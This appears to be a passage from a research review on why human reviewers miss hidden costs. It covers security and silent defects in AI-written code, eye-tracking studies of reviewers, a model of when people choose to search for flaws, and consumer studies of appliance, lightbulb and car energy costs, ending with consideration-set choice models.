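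Liu, Nguyen and colleagues scored ties in the same way. The developers' majority answers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. In 73.9% of the 207 security pairs, or about 153, the majority judged the two programs equally secure. When the majority saw a difference, it was usually right, choosing the secure program in about 47 pairs and the vulnerable one in about 7.

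These are majority answers, so they don't directly show how often each developer notices a vulnerability. Two developers who miss one can outvote a third who sees it. If all three noticed vulnerabilities independently and at the same rate, each would need to notice about 31% of them for a majority to notice 23%. In practice, a vulnerability that one developer overlooks is probably hard for the others to notice too, so the individual rate could be closer to 23%.

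Some of the low score could still reflect a lack of concern. A developer who thinks security is unimportant may put less effort into the comparison, or may notice a difference but answer "equal" because it seems too small to matter. But lack of effort does not fit the times well, since developers spent about 9 minutes on each efficiency or security pair and 6.8 on each correctness pair.

The developers all reported high (80.8%) or very high (19.2%) confidence in their security judgments. They scored much better on efficiency, yet only 11.3% of those judgments came with very high confidence. A labelling project that used confidence as an auxiliary signal (evidence beyond the choice itself) and treated low-confidence answers as likely misses would have flagged none of the security judgments.

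### What a wrong answer can still mean

If the developers' indifference to the future does not explain the security score, they may not have seen the relevant difference. In one correctness pair, for example, the task was to count certain lower-case letters in a text, and all three developers overlooked the words "lower-case". Indifference to the future cannot explain this mistake, because the program that ignored the requirement gave wrong answers immediately.

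Developers may also see the difference without understanding why it is dangerous. In one security pair, both programs looked up a running process by its identification number. The first passed the request through the operating system's shell, a program that runs typed commands, so an attacker could enter a harmful command in place of the number. The second called the lookup program directly, so the same command would have remained harmless text. All three developers judged the first program more secure, so they evidently thought they saw a difference.

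A developer who doesn't see a difference and one who doesn't understand it both have a low p, because neither has detected the hidden cost. Highlighting the relevant line may be enough for a developer who skimmed past it, but one who doesn't know what a shell can do needs an explanation. An eye tracker could help tell them apart by recording whether each developer looked at the line.

The answer key could also be wrong. It came from static analysers, tools that check code for known problems without running it. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues took programs that these tools had flagged, asked the language model GPT-4o to repair them, and kept the pairs in which the repaired version passed the same checks. If a tool flagged code that was harmless in its context, "equally secure" was the right answer. *SeRe* cites a study in which 76% of the warnings from a combination of such tools were irrelevant.

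The best language models of 2024 agreed with the answer key on about 99% of the security pairs, so a reader who knew what to look for could find the difference in the code. But the models may have learned the same rules that the analyser applies, so their agreement does not prove that every flagged program was dangerous. Even if half of the developers' 153 ties were right, they would have missed a real difference in about 76 pairs, more than the 47 on which they agreed with the answer key.

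Naming a criterion also makes people look for it, as the instruction did in the 2022 experiment. The developers' security answers therefore probably overstate how often they would notice the same flaws if someone asked only which program they preferred. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with AI models they had trained to compare code, but not with people. When they removed the criterion from the request, one model's security score fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and another's from 91.8% to 73.9%.

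## Silent defects in a coding agent's work

People who supervise a coding agent are rarely told which criterion to judge by or warned that something is wrong. The agent edits the files, the tests pass, and a person decides whether the work is finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in an agent's code and recorded what 36 people did before they accepted it. Besides the final decision, the records show whether someone checked the code, whether that check could have exposed the defect, and whether the person understood the result.

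Most participants who accepted defective code showed no sign of recognising the defect. But some participants said they sometimes choose not to look closely, and they can miss a flaw because they care little about it.

### Six tasks with a coding agent

Each participant completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked the agent to write a function, and could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. The function had to pass a set of hidden tests before they could submit it. Participants were told in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

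In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a blatant defect that made the tests fail, and one with a silent defect that the tests did not catch. In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the version with the silent defect ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

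Unlike technical debt, a silent defect does harm as soon as someone gives the function the wrong input. The defect in the experiment also broke a requirement that participants had in writing. Impatience is therefore an unlikely reason for accepting it, and the experiment is better evidence about whether participants noticed the defect than about whether they discounted it.

### Where the checking stopped

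The team had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them and left it in place in the other 43. The table shows how each attempt ended.

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the mandatory tests | 6 |
| The participant made further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| The participant checked a relevant risk, but not the one behind the defect | 5 |
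| The participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants almost always did some extra checking. The largest group of failures came from generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. One participant did better by noticing that the example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, as the task required. The code failed when the participant tested this.

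In 26 of the 28 successful attempts, participants followed the full sequence from a relevant check to a fix. They fixed the other two defects without a targeted test, in at least one case by reading the code. In 39 of the 43 failures, the researchers found no sign that the participant had recognised the defect. If we count the two fixes without a targeted test as noticed, participants noticed the defect in all 28 successes and the other four failures. That is 32 of 71 attempts, which puts the noticing probability p at about 45%.

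However, the researchers inferred recognition from messages, tests and edits, so they could not distinguish a participant who missed the faulty line from one who read it, understood it and let it pass without typing anything. The coding also involved judgement. A second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

The 45% is an average over very different defects. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 attempts fixed a function that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. The fix rate also rose with programming knowledge, from 17% of the silent defects for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

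Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had fared. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They made extra checks about as often as before, but were more likely to recognise the defect when an attempt had produced evidence of it. They did so in 11 of 15 such attempts in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, so the feedback may have worked much like the security instruction in Braz's experiment. But every participant received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

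A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Confidence, time and pauses in typing

Participants missed a silent defect 43 times, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). Confidence was a poor guide to missed flaws, as it was when developers compared programs for security.

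Asking how thoroughly people had checked was more useful. They rated their thoroughness 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others, so the rating is informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings.

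Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on attempts in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking.

Participants also paused more in successful attempts, going without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones. This is a large difference, about 1.3 standard deviations, with a rough 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.8 if we treat every attempt as independent. The true uncertainty is greater because most people contributed two attempts and the team examined 21 keyboard and cursor measures. Participants may have spent the pauses reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs, but the keyboard log isn't enough to confirm this.

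### What eye movements can show

Participants in the silent-defect study wore smart glasses that recorded fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) and saccades (the quick jumps between them). In the pooled data, they made 147 fixations per minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they missed it. But the 16 people who had one success and one failure made about 7 more fixations per minute in their successful attempt. The pooled difference may therefore reflect which people tended to succeed.

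Dissanayake and colleagues estimated that a higher fixation rate multiplied the odds of a fix by 1.67 (95% interval 0.87 to 3.22), after adjusting for time on task, round and task order. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In the same analysis, the estimated multiplier for longer time on task was 5.32 (interval 2.50 to 11.35).

These fixation rates cover everything that a person looked at. It is more informative to ask whether the person looked at the flaw itself, as radiology researchers have done for decades. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine studied radiologists who missed lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer, on chest X-rays. They sorted the misses into three types:

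- **Search error:** the radiologist never looked at the nodule (about 30% of misses).
- **Recognition error:** the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds and moved on (about 25%).
- **Decision error:** the radiologist looked for longer but did not report a nodule (about 45%).

The 600-millisecond limit is crude because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single limit may misclassify errors, as *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* warns. The proportions also vary by task. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, search errors almost disappeared when readers viewed a simulated flight through the colon. So we cannot assume that the same proportions apply to code reviewers.

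Search and recognition errors both lower p, the chance that reviewers notice a flaw. If reviewers look at a flaw 90% of the time and recognise it half of those times, p is 45%. Getting them to look at it every time would raise p only to 50%.

A decision error is harder to classify. A radiologist who studies a nodule and wrongly judges it harmless has misidentified it, but a reviewer who studies a duplicated function and leaves it in may know exactly what it is. Both look at the right place for a long time, so eye movements alone cannot show whether a reviewer misjudged the flaw or gave it little weight.

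Programmers sometimes look at flaws without recognising them. In *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (2025), Smith, Wallace and colleagues paid 21 programmers $100 an hour to find known bugs in three large programs. For each bug, the programmers had a report describing its symptoms and up to 30 minutes to find it. They knew that a bug existed and had no reason not to report it, yet only about 18% of their answers gave the right location with correct reasoning. Those who failed had often looked at the right line, at least briefly.

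When programmers succeeded, they often returned to the faulty line or stayed on it longer. This may have helped them understand the bug, but they may also have gone back because they already suspected that line. Smith and colleagues add that some participants did worse than others throughout, so the difference may partly reflect skill.

A long look can also be a sign of confusion. Riegel Correia, Pinto-Albuquerque and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Industrial Cybersecurity Training*, asked 12 security professionals to find the main vulnerability in each of five short programs. All 12 found the SQL injection, spending 23 seconds on the vulnerable lines on average. Only half found a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, although they spent 100 seconds on the lines containing it. Across the five programs, people who missed a vulnerability looked at the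 relevant lines for longer on average than people who found it. But heat maps of where they looked suggested the opposite for most of the programs, and it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion from 12 participants.

#### Code with an AI label

People may review code differently if they believe a machine wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with 32 software practitioners. Each reviewed four Python files written entirely by people. The researchers labelled some segments as AI-generated and varied the labels between participants, so that some saw a segment with the label and others saw it without.

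Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.09 to 0.56). The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line segment, but made little difference to very short segments. Average saccade length did not change (estimate 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10). Longer saccades suggest skimming rather than line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough.

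That conclusion relies heavily on saccade length. A reviewer can read at the same pace and think harder about each line, which would lengthen fixations but not shorten saccades. Some participants also compared the code with the AI prompt shown in the label, which is a useful check but takes time. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether the label raised p.

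By contrast, the earlier *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) found that programmers spent less time looking at code from the AI assistant Copilot than at code written with a human partner (averages of 585 milliseconds against 664 and 696). Those programmers were trying to write a program, while Khojah's participants were only reviewing code. The person who asked an agent for code may therefore read it less closely than a colleague who later sees it with a label.

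#### Raters who skip the end

Mouse movements can show which parts of AI outputs raters read when comparing them. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people online to compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with three people judging each pair. They blurred all the text on the screen, so raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. In 54% of trials, the rater went back to a section after leaving it. Raters tended to skip the later parts of responses, so they may never see a hidden cost near the end of a long answer.

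This method needs no special equipment, but having to uncover each word may change how people read. Webcams are less intrusive. *GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer has viewed and for how long. De Langis and colleagues consider webcams too imprecise to follow the small eye movements of reading, but less precision could be enough for a project that only checks whether a function ever appeared on the screen.

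Raters may skip text because they lose concentration or because they decide the rest is not worth reading, and a record of what they skipped does not show which reason applied.

### Choosing not to look

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, and several described making that decision. One said he would not use an AI's output directly in high-priority work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. Another examined the output at first and stopped once the system seemed to be doing a good job. A third knew that he should check more and called his failure to do so "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others were less deliberate, including one who said that when she was busy, she "might not even realize" that she had stopped thinking about the output.

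Some participants in the experiment made the same choice. One said less effort was needed because the tasks "felt low stakes". *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers tended to avoid the effort of understanding code when finishing the task was the priority.

The earlier model of two raters can be extended to include this decision. Suppose a rater is about to choose the program with the visible advantage b, and wonders whether to search it for a hidden cost first. Let q be the chance that it has such a flaw and s the chance that a search would find it. If she finds the flaw, she can switch to the clean program and avoid a cost that counts as Dc, but she gives up b. Searching takes effort k, measured on the same scale. The search is worthwhile when

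q × s × (Dc − b) > k.

Assume that she always picks the program she values more, and let q = 0.2, s = 0.8, c = 3, b = 1 and k = 0.08. Suspicion alone will not make her switch, because a 20% chance of a cost of 3 counts as at most 0.6, less than the advantage of 1. She searches if 0.16 × (3D − 1) is greater than 0.08, that is, if D is above 0.5.

| Total weight D | Expected gain from searching | Does she search? | Would she reject the debt if shown it? |
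|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | No | No |
| 0.4 | 0.032 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.128 | Yes | Yes |

The rater with D = 0.4 would reject the indebted program if someone pointed out the debt, because the debt counts as 1.2 against an advantage of 1. But she doesn't expect searching for debt to be worth the effort, so she chooses the program without noticing it. She missed the cost because she gave it too little weight to look for it.

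This is a problem for any model that treats noticing and weight as independent. Suppose half of the raters have D = 0.4 and half have D = 0.6, and every indebted program gets the same visible advantage. Only the raters with D = 0.6 search for the debt, and they find it 80% of the time, so 40% of all comparisons produce a flag, always from a rater with D = 0.6. If all raters were shown a smaller cost of c = 2, the half with D = 0.4 would accept it, because 0.4 × 2 is less than 1. An analyst who assumes that the raters who raised no flag care just as much and were merely unlucky would wrongly predict that all raters would reject it.

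Delay causes a similar error. Suppose a rater has a concern weight of 1 and a yearly discount factor of 0.8 (a discount rate of 25%). A cost due in one year has D = 0.8, so she searches for it. At four years D is about 0.41, so she doesn't search, although she would still reject the debt if shown it. An analyst who assumes full attention sees her accept the debt and concludes that D is below one third, which implies a discount rate above about 32%. She is impatient, but the analyst overstates how impatient because her impatience also reduced her attention.

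The condition also fits how people's care rose and fell in the experiment. A visible failure gives a rater reason to think flaws are common. If her estimate of q rises from 0.2 to 0.6, she searches whenever D is above about 0.39, so the rater with D = 0.4 now searches too. If a run of correct outputs instead lowers the estimate to 0.1, D must exceed about 0.67, and even the rater with D = 0.6 stops searching.

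We cannot tell how many of the 39 unrecognised defects came from such decisions. Participants ran only the mandatory tests in 6 attempts, but they may also have chosen to spend little effort in some of the 23 attempts with generic checks. An eye tracker could show that a participant did not read a function, but not whether they chose to skip it or overlooked it.

Making the search easier can help in either case. If a code checker reduced the effort k from 0.08 to 0.02, the rater with D = 0.4 would start to search, even though she cares no more about maintenance than before.

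## Energy costs of appliances and cars

A shopper comparing air conditioners also has to decide whether a hidden cost is worth looking for. She can see the price on the tag, but not the running cost, which she will pay through her electricity bills over the next ten years. To estimate it, she needs the machine's efficiency, the price of electricity and a guess at how often she will use the machine. Economists have studied such purchases since the 1970s because shoppers often turn down efficient models that would soon pay for themselves.

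Energy costs are simpler than maintenance costs in that they come in dollars, like the price. A shopper who pays her own bills should therefore mind a dollar of electricity about as much as a dollar on the price tag. This puts the concern weight w close to 1, so the main unknowns are how patient she is and whether she noticed the cost.

### From electricity bills to a discount rate

Suppose an efficient air conditioner costs $100 more than an ordinary one and saves $20 of electricity a year for ten years. If the first year's saving counts in full and δ is the yearly discount factor, the savings are worth

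20 × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ⁹).

At a discount rate of 5% a year, the energy savings are worth $162, so the shopper should pay the extra $100 for the efficient model. At 25% they are worth $89, so she should not. The two options break even at about 20%, so an analyst who sees her refuse the efficient model infers that her discount rate is above that.

The inference assumes that the shopper expects to save the whole $20 a year. A shopper who discounts at 5% but expects only 55% of the saving also values it at $89 and refuses the efficient model.

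Jerry Hausman (1979), in *Individual discount rates and the purchase and utilization of energy-using durables*, applied this reasoning to 65 American households that had bought room air conditioners in 1975 and 1976. He divided the models of each size into low, medium and high efficiency, and estimated how strongly price and running cost affected which level a household chose. An extra dollar on the price put buyers off about as much as running costs that were 23 cents a year higher. Given an average life of 9.94 years, that implies a discount rate of 26.4%. The rate is 24.1% with the median life of 8.49 years, and it fell to 14.8% when Hausman allowed efficient models to last longer than others.

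These figures are imprecise. Hausman's estimate of the effect of running costs has a standard error more than half as large as the estimate. If we move the estimate up or down by one standard error, holding everything else fixed, the implied rate ranges from about 10% to about 115%.

The rate fell as income rose, from 39% for households in the $10,000 class to 17% at $25,000 and 8.9% at $35,000. It was 89% in the poorest class and 5.1% in the richest, but those classes contained only six and three households. In a comment on Hausman's article the following year, Dermot Gately reported that refrigerator purchases implied rates of 45% to 300%.

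### Four explanations for a high rate

The buyers Hausman studied may have been impatient, as the analyst in the example assumes. Hausman notes that economists from Arthur Pigou onward had written of a "defective telescopic faculty", meaning that people see the future as smaller than it is.

Buyers may also have been unable to borrow cheaply. Credit cards in most states charged 18%, so a household that had to put the efficient model on a card had good reason to reject any saving that returned less than that, however patient it was. This fits the high discount rates among poorer households, which had little money saved. But poorer buyers also tend to have less education, so they may have known less about running costs.

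A third possibility is that buyers did not know the running cost. Almost every air conditioner sold in those years had a tag showing its efficiency rating and the range of ratings for models of that size. Hausman argues that this information was enough for an informed choice, but he does not assume that everyone worked out the running cost. Finally, a buyer may know that electricity is expensive but not think of it in the shop.

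A cheap loan should help a buyer who is short of credit, and a dollar figure for the running cost should help one who doesn't know it. A reminder may be enough for someone who knows the cost but forgets to consider it. None of these should do much for a buyer who is simply impatient. But a message that states the running cost also reminds people of it, so an information experiment can't easily tell ignorance from forgetfulness, both of which lower the noticing probability p.

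The efficient product may also be worse in some other way, such as having a noisier motor. An analyst who overlooks the noise will mistake buyers' dislike of it for a lack of interest in savings.

### Measuring patience separately

To measure time preferences directly, Richard Newell and Juha Siikamäki asked 1,200 American homeowners to choose between $1,000 today and a larger sum in a year. *Individual Discount Rates and Energy-Efficient Purchasing*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports that some would wait for $1,020, while others wanted thousands of dollars extra. About half chose to wait when the later sum was $1,124. NBER puts that half's discount rates at 11% or lower, though the simple formula used here gives about 12%.

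In *Individual Time Preferences and Energy Efficiency*, Newell and Siikamäki report that the homeowners' discount rates affected which products they chose, how quickly they wanted an investment to pay for itself, and whether they claimed tax credits for efficient equipment. Impatience therefore explains at least some of the reluctance to pay for efficiency.

With a separate measure of patience, researchers can also estimate how much of the cost a shopper took into account. Suppose a shopper's answers about money imply a discount rate of 11%, but her choice of air conditioner implies 25%. In the earlier example, the savings are worth $131 at 11%, but she acts as if they were worth $89. She is therefore responding to about 68% of the savings, and impatience cannot explain the other 32%.

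The measured discount rate may reflect more than patience. Homeowners with low incomes or low credit scores had higher rates, and someone who needs cash for an overdue bill may take $1,000 today over a larger sum later without caring any less about next year. Newell and Siikamäki also ran experiments that varied the energy information on appliance labels, although the choices were hypothetical. If a clearer label changes what people choose while their measured patience stays the same, some of them were probably unaware of the energy cost when they saw the original label.

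### Telling shoppers what a lightbulb costs to run

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) gave shoppers that missing information and watched what they bought. The study focused on compact fluorescent lightbulbs (CFLs), which use about a quarter of the electricity of traditional incandescent bulbs and last about eight times as long.

In an online experiment, 1,533 people from across the United States each had $10 to spend. Most of them made 15 choices between one CFL and a pack of four incandescent bulbs at different prices, read two screens of information, and then made the same 15 choices again. The researchers carried out one of the choices for real, so a careless answer could leave people with bulbs they didn't want.

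A randomly chosen majority of participants saw a screen explaining that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a CFL. They then took a quiz on the difference, and 89% eventually typed the right answer. The control group read about the number of lightbulbs in American buildings and about sales trends.

The cost information raised the extra amount people would pay for the CFL by $2.30 on average, with a 90% interval of about $1.70 to $2.90. When the two packs cost the same, about 77% of informed people chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the control group. The effect was about the same for informed people who also read that CFLs contain mercury and take time to warm up, which makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers.

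So some shoppers had not taken the running cost into account, but $2.30 is small compared with the savings. Even at a discount rate of 25%, saving $5 a year for eight years is worth about $21. Many people presumably knew about the savings already, and some may have expected to break or discard the bulb early. Others may have understood the figure and still given little weight to small savings spread over years. The price list also could not measure a preference worth more than $10. Excluding people who had already reached either end of the list, the average effect was just over $3.

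More patient people, those with higher discount factors in a survey after the experiment, were also willing to pay more for CFLs before they had read anything.

#### The same information in a shop

The second experiment took place in four large home improvement stores in Boston, New York and Washington. Research assistants offered customers a discount for answering a few questions. They then showed a randomly chosen half of the 1,087 participants what each type of bulb would cost to run, based on the customer's own expected use, and left the aisle before the customer chose. Some customers, also chosen at random, received a coupon for an extra 20% off CFLs.

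The information raised the share choosing CFLs by 0.4 percentage points among the 793 people in the main analysis, all of whom bought a bulb that could have been a CFL. The 90% interval runs from −5.0 to +5.8, so the effect could be zero or a modest gain. The coupon, worth about 63 cents a bulb, raised the share by about 10 points, which shows that many customers had not settled on a type of bulb before they arrived.

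Allcott and Taubinsky suggest several reasons for the difference between the experiments. The stores already displayed information about electricity use, so the control group may have been well informed. Customers also had hundreds of packages to choose from and other errands to do, and they didn't have to absorb the figures for a quiz. The people were different too, since those who prefer incandescent bulbs, which burn out sooner, have to visit the lighting aisle more often.

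The two outcomes also measure different things, because information can make a CFL more attractive to someone without changing what they buy. In the online experiment, information raised the CFL's value by $2.11 for people who had slightly preferred incandescent bulbs, but it changed the CFL's market share only about as much as a 94-cent price cut would. A store experiment that records only purchases could miss many such changes. Near ordinary prices, the two experiments' effects on market share differed by more than chance would readily explain (p-value 0.015), but at a small discount they did not.

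### Fuel costs and new cars

Many car buyers do not seem to know what their fuel will cost, even though they have more reason to work it out than lightbulb buyers do, because a car's fuel costs much more than a bulb's electricity. In *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?*, Allcott and Knittel (2019) ran one experiment at seven Ford dealerships and another online. They asked buyers to estimate the fuel costs of the two cars they were considering most seriously. Only 47% of buyers at the dealerships and 33% of those online correctly identified which car would cost less to fuel. Most of the others gave the same figure for both, though some may have been rounding.

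The researchers showed a randomly chosen group of participants what fuel for each car would cost, based on the participants' own driving. To make these costs vivid, the researchers compared them with familiar purchases, such as gallons of milk or tickets to Hawaii. Online participants had to answer questions about the figures correctly before they could continue. Months later, the researchers asked everyone what they had bought.

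Allcott and Knittel measured the result in gallons of fuel per 100 miles, so a successful intervention would produce a negative number. The table shows their results next to those for lightbulbs.

| Experiment | Buyers in main estimate | Effect of information | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulbs, online | 1,188 | $2.30 more for a CFL | $1.70 to $2.90 |
| Lightbulbs, in shops | 793 | 0.4 points more choosing CFLs | −5.0 to +5.8 points |
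| Cars, dealerships | 375 | 0.11 gallons more per 100 miles | −0.06 to about +0.28 |
| Cars, online | 1,489 | 0.03 gallons more per 100 miles | −0.04 to about +0.10 |

A car that gets 25 miles per gallon uses 4 gallons per 100 miles, so the intervals rule out all but a very small improvement among these buyers. The dealership result is a less reliable guide to the whole country, because when Allcott and Knittel weighted that sample to resemble American buyers of new cars, the interval included reductions as large as 0.49 gallons.

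Timing may explain part of the contrast with the online lightbulb experiment, in which people chose minutes after reading the figures, while car buyers had months to forget what they were told. Only 48% of the informed group at the dealerships later recalled receiving fuel cost information. In the control group, which had received none, 16% said they had.

But forgetting is not the whole explanation. Straight after the online quiz, participants estimated how likely they were to buy each of their two cars. The information shifted these estimates towards the more efficient car, but this lowered expected fuel use by an average of only 0.032 gallons per 100 miles, compared with 0.39 if every participant had switched from their first choice to the more efficient of the two. Participants had just seen the costs and answered questions about them, so a low noticing probability is unlikely to explain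 the small change. They may have cared more about other features, or been reluctant to revise an answer given a few minutes earlier.

Participants' answers to another question also suggest that they gave fuel savings little weight. Those in the control group would pay $464 on average for an extra 5 miles per gallon, which would save them $266 a year, so they wanted their money back in less than two years. Informed participants would pay about $92 less. Allcott and Knittel found no clear sign that participants had overestimated fuel costs, which could have explained why informed participants would pay less. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up survey.

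### What a null result can show

If information about running costs has no effect on purchases, buyers may already have known what they needed to know, but they may also have ignored the information, distrusted it, or forgotten it before they reached the shop.

The model of the two raters makes this more precise. Suppose information raises the noticing probability from p₀ to p₁. The share of buyers who pick the product with the hidden running cost then falls by

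(p₁ − p₀) × (L(b) − L(b − Dc)),

where b is the visible advantage, c the running cost and D its total weight. The first factor is how much the information improved noticing, and the second is how much noticing changes the choice. If either is zero, the information has no effect.

With b = 1 and c = 3, as before, if buyers give the cost full weight (D = 1), raising the probability of noticing it by 10 percentage points reduces the share who pick the costly product by about 6 points. If they give it a fifth of that weight (D = 0.2), the probability has to rise by 46 points to have the same effect. An experimenter who sees a 6-point fall cannot tell these cases apart without a separate measure of noticing, taken as close as possible to the purchase.

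A quiz can test what people understand when they receive the information, but not what they remember when they buy a car. Allcott and Knittel therefore looked separately at people who bought relatively soon after the experiment, and again found no effect. For online buyers, the estimate was 0.01 gallons per 100 miles, with a standard error of 0.06. This makes forgetting less plausible as the main reason for the lack of effect, although even these buyers could have forgotten some of the figures.

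Individual choices can also change when the average effect is zero. If half of buyers overestimate a car's fuel cost and half underestimate it, correct information will push them in opposite directions. Average fuel use may then stay the same even though many buyers end up with a car that suits them better. This could well have happened in the car experiments, because buyers' estimates varied widely.

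To treat the $2.30 as a measure of what shoppers had missed, Allcott and Taubinsky had to make the stronger assumption that their screens informed everyone who had been uninformed, drew full attention to energy costs and did nothing else. They describe this as an approximation. The true figure is larger if some people read the screen without taking it in, and smaller if the screen also made people feel they ought to save energy.

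### When a car's official rating changes

Economists can also study how buyers weigh fuel costs without an experiment, by comparing what they pay for cars with different fuel economy. Allcott and Knittel cite a 2010 review of 25 studies, in which 12 found that buyers undervalued fuel economy, five found that they overvalued it and eight found no consistent error. The comparison is difficult partly because efficient cars often differ in size and power as well.

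A correction to Hyundai and Kia's mileage ratings allowed a cleaner comparison. The two companies had overstated the mileage of more than 1.6 million cars from the 2011 to 2013 model years and had to lower the official ratings by one to six miles per gallon, according to *Consumer Myopia* (2024), an issue of the economics newsletter Plausibly Exogenous. People who had already bought the cars received compensation, but later buyers did not. Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2021) used the correction as a natural experiment in *Consumer myopia in vehicle purchases*.

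The cars stayed the same, so any fall in their price after the correction can indicate how much buyers valued the lost mileage. Suppose a rating falls from 30 to 28 miles per gallon. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year and pays $3 a gallon, the expected fuel bill rises by about $86 a year. Over ten years, discounted at 5%, the increase comes to about $695. If the price fell by only $350, an analyst who assumed every buyer had noticed the new rating would infer a discount rate of about 29%.

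Buyers who discount at 5% and count only half of the change would produce the same price. Bad publicity could also lower the price for reasons unrelated to fuel. The natural experiment keeps the product's other features fixed, which removes one rival explanation for a high implied rate. A researcher would still need to know who had seen the new rating to tell whether buyers missed it or gave it little weight.

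## Estimating what choosers considered from their choices alone

To find out who had seen a car's new rating, a researcher would normally ask the buyers. Some economists try to infer such things from purchases alone, using consideration-set models, which divide a choice into two stages. In the first stage, the shopper arrives at a consideration set, the options she actually compares. In the second, she picks the best of them. The share of shoppers who choose option j is then

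share(j) = Σ π(C) × s(j | C),

where π(C) is the chance that a shopper considers exactly the set C, s(j | C) is the chance that she picks j from that set, and the sum runs over all sets that contain j.

The formula has the same ambiguity as a rater's label. A brand may have 10% of the market because everybody considers it but few people like it, or because few people consider it but nearly all of them buy it. Researchers have usually separated these cases by asking people what they considered, or by assuming that some variable affects only consideration or only choice. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) proves that choices can be enough without either method, if attention responds to prices or other features in certain ways.

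### How attention breaks a symmetry

Suppose customers can keep their current insurance plan or move to a rival. Someone who compares the two will respond equally to a $100 rise in the current plan's price and a $100 cut in the rival's, because either change makes the rival $100 cheaper relative to the current plan. Standard models of choice imply this symmetry when a dollar counts the same on either plan.

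Now suppose only 20% of customers are "awake" and compare the plans, while the other 80% keep their current plan without looking. At equal prices, half of the awake customers choose the rival, which gives it 10% of the market. When the rival is $100 cheaper, 60% of the awake customers choose it.

If the rival cuts its price by $100, only the 20% of customers who are attentive notice. 60% of them choose the rival, so its share rises only to 20% × 60% = 12%. If the current plan raises its price by $100 instead, the increase makes more customers attentive. With 30% now attentive, the rival's share becomes 30% × 60% = 18%.

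An analyst who sees only the two shares can divide 18% by 12% and get 1.5. The awake customers face the same price difference in both cases, so the 60% cancels, and 1.5 is the growth in the number who are awake. For small price changes, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's formula is

∂log μ/∂x₀ = (1/s₁) × (∂s₁/∂x₀ − ∂s₀/∂x₁),

where μ is the share of customers who are awake, x₀ and x₁ are the prices of the current plan and the rival, and s₀ and s₁ are their market shares. If everyone compares both plans, the two terms in the last bracket are equal and the result is zero.

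This gives the growth in μ but not its level. To find the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone compares plans if their current one gets bad enough. Suppose a $500 increase in the current plan's price makes everyone compare, and 90% choose the rival. If the rival had cut its price by $500 instead, only the original 20% would have compared plans, and 90% of them would have switched, which is 18% of everyone. Dividing that 18% by 90% gives the original 20%. Prices rarely vary that much, so in practice the analyst assumes a particular curve for μ, such as the logistic, and fits it to the smaller changes in the data.

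In a second version of the model, each option has its own chance of being noticed, which depends only on that option's features. In a hybrid of the two versions, some customers don't compare the options at all, and the others compare only some of them.

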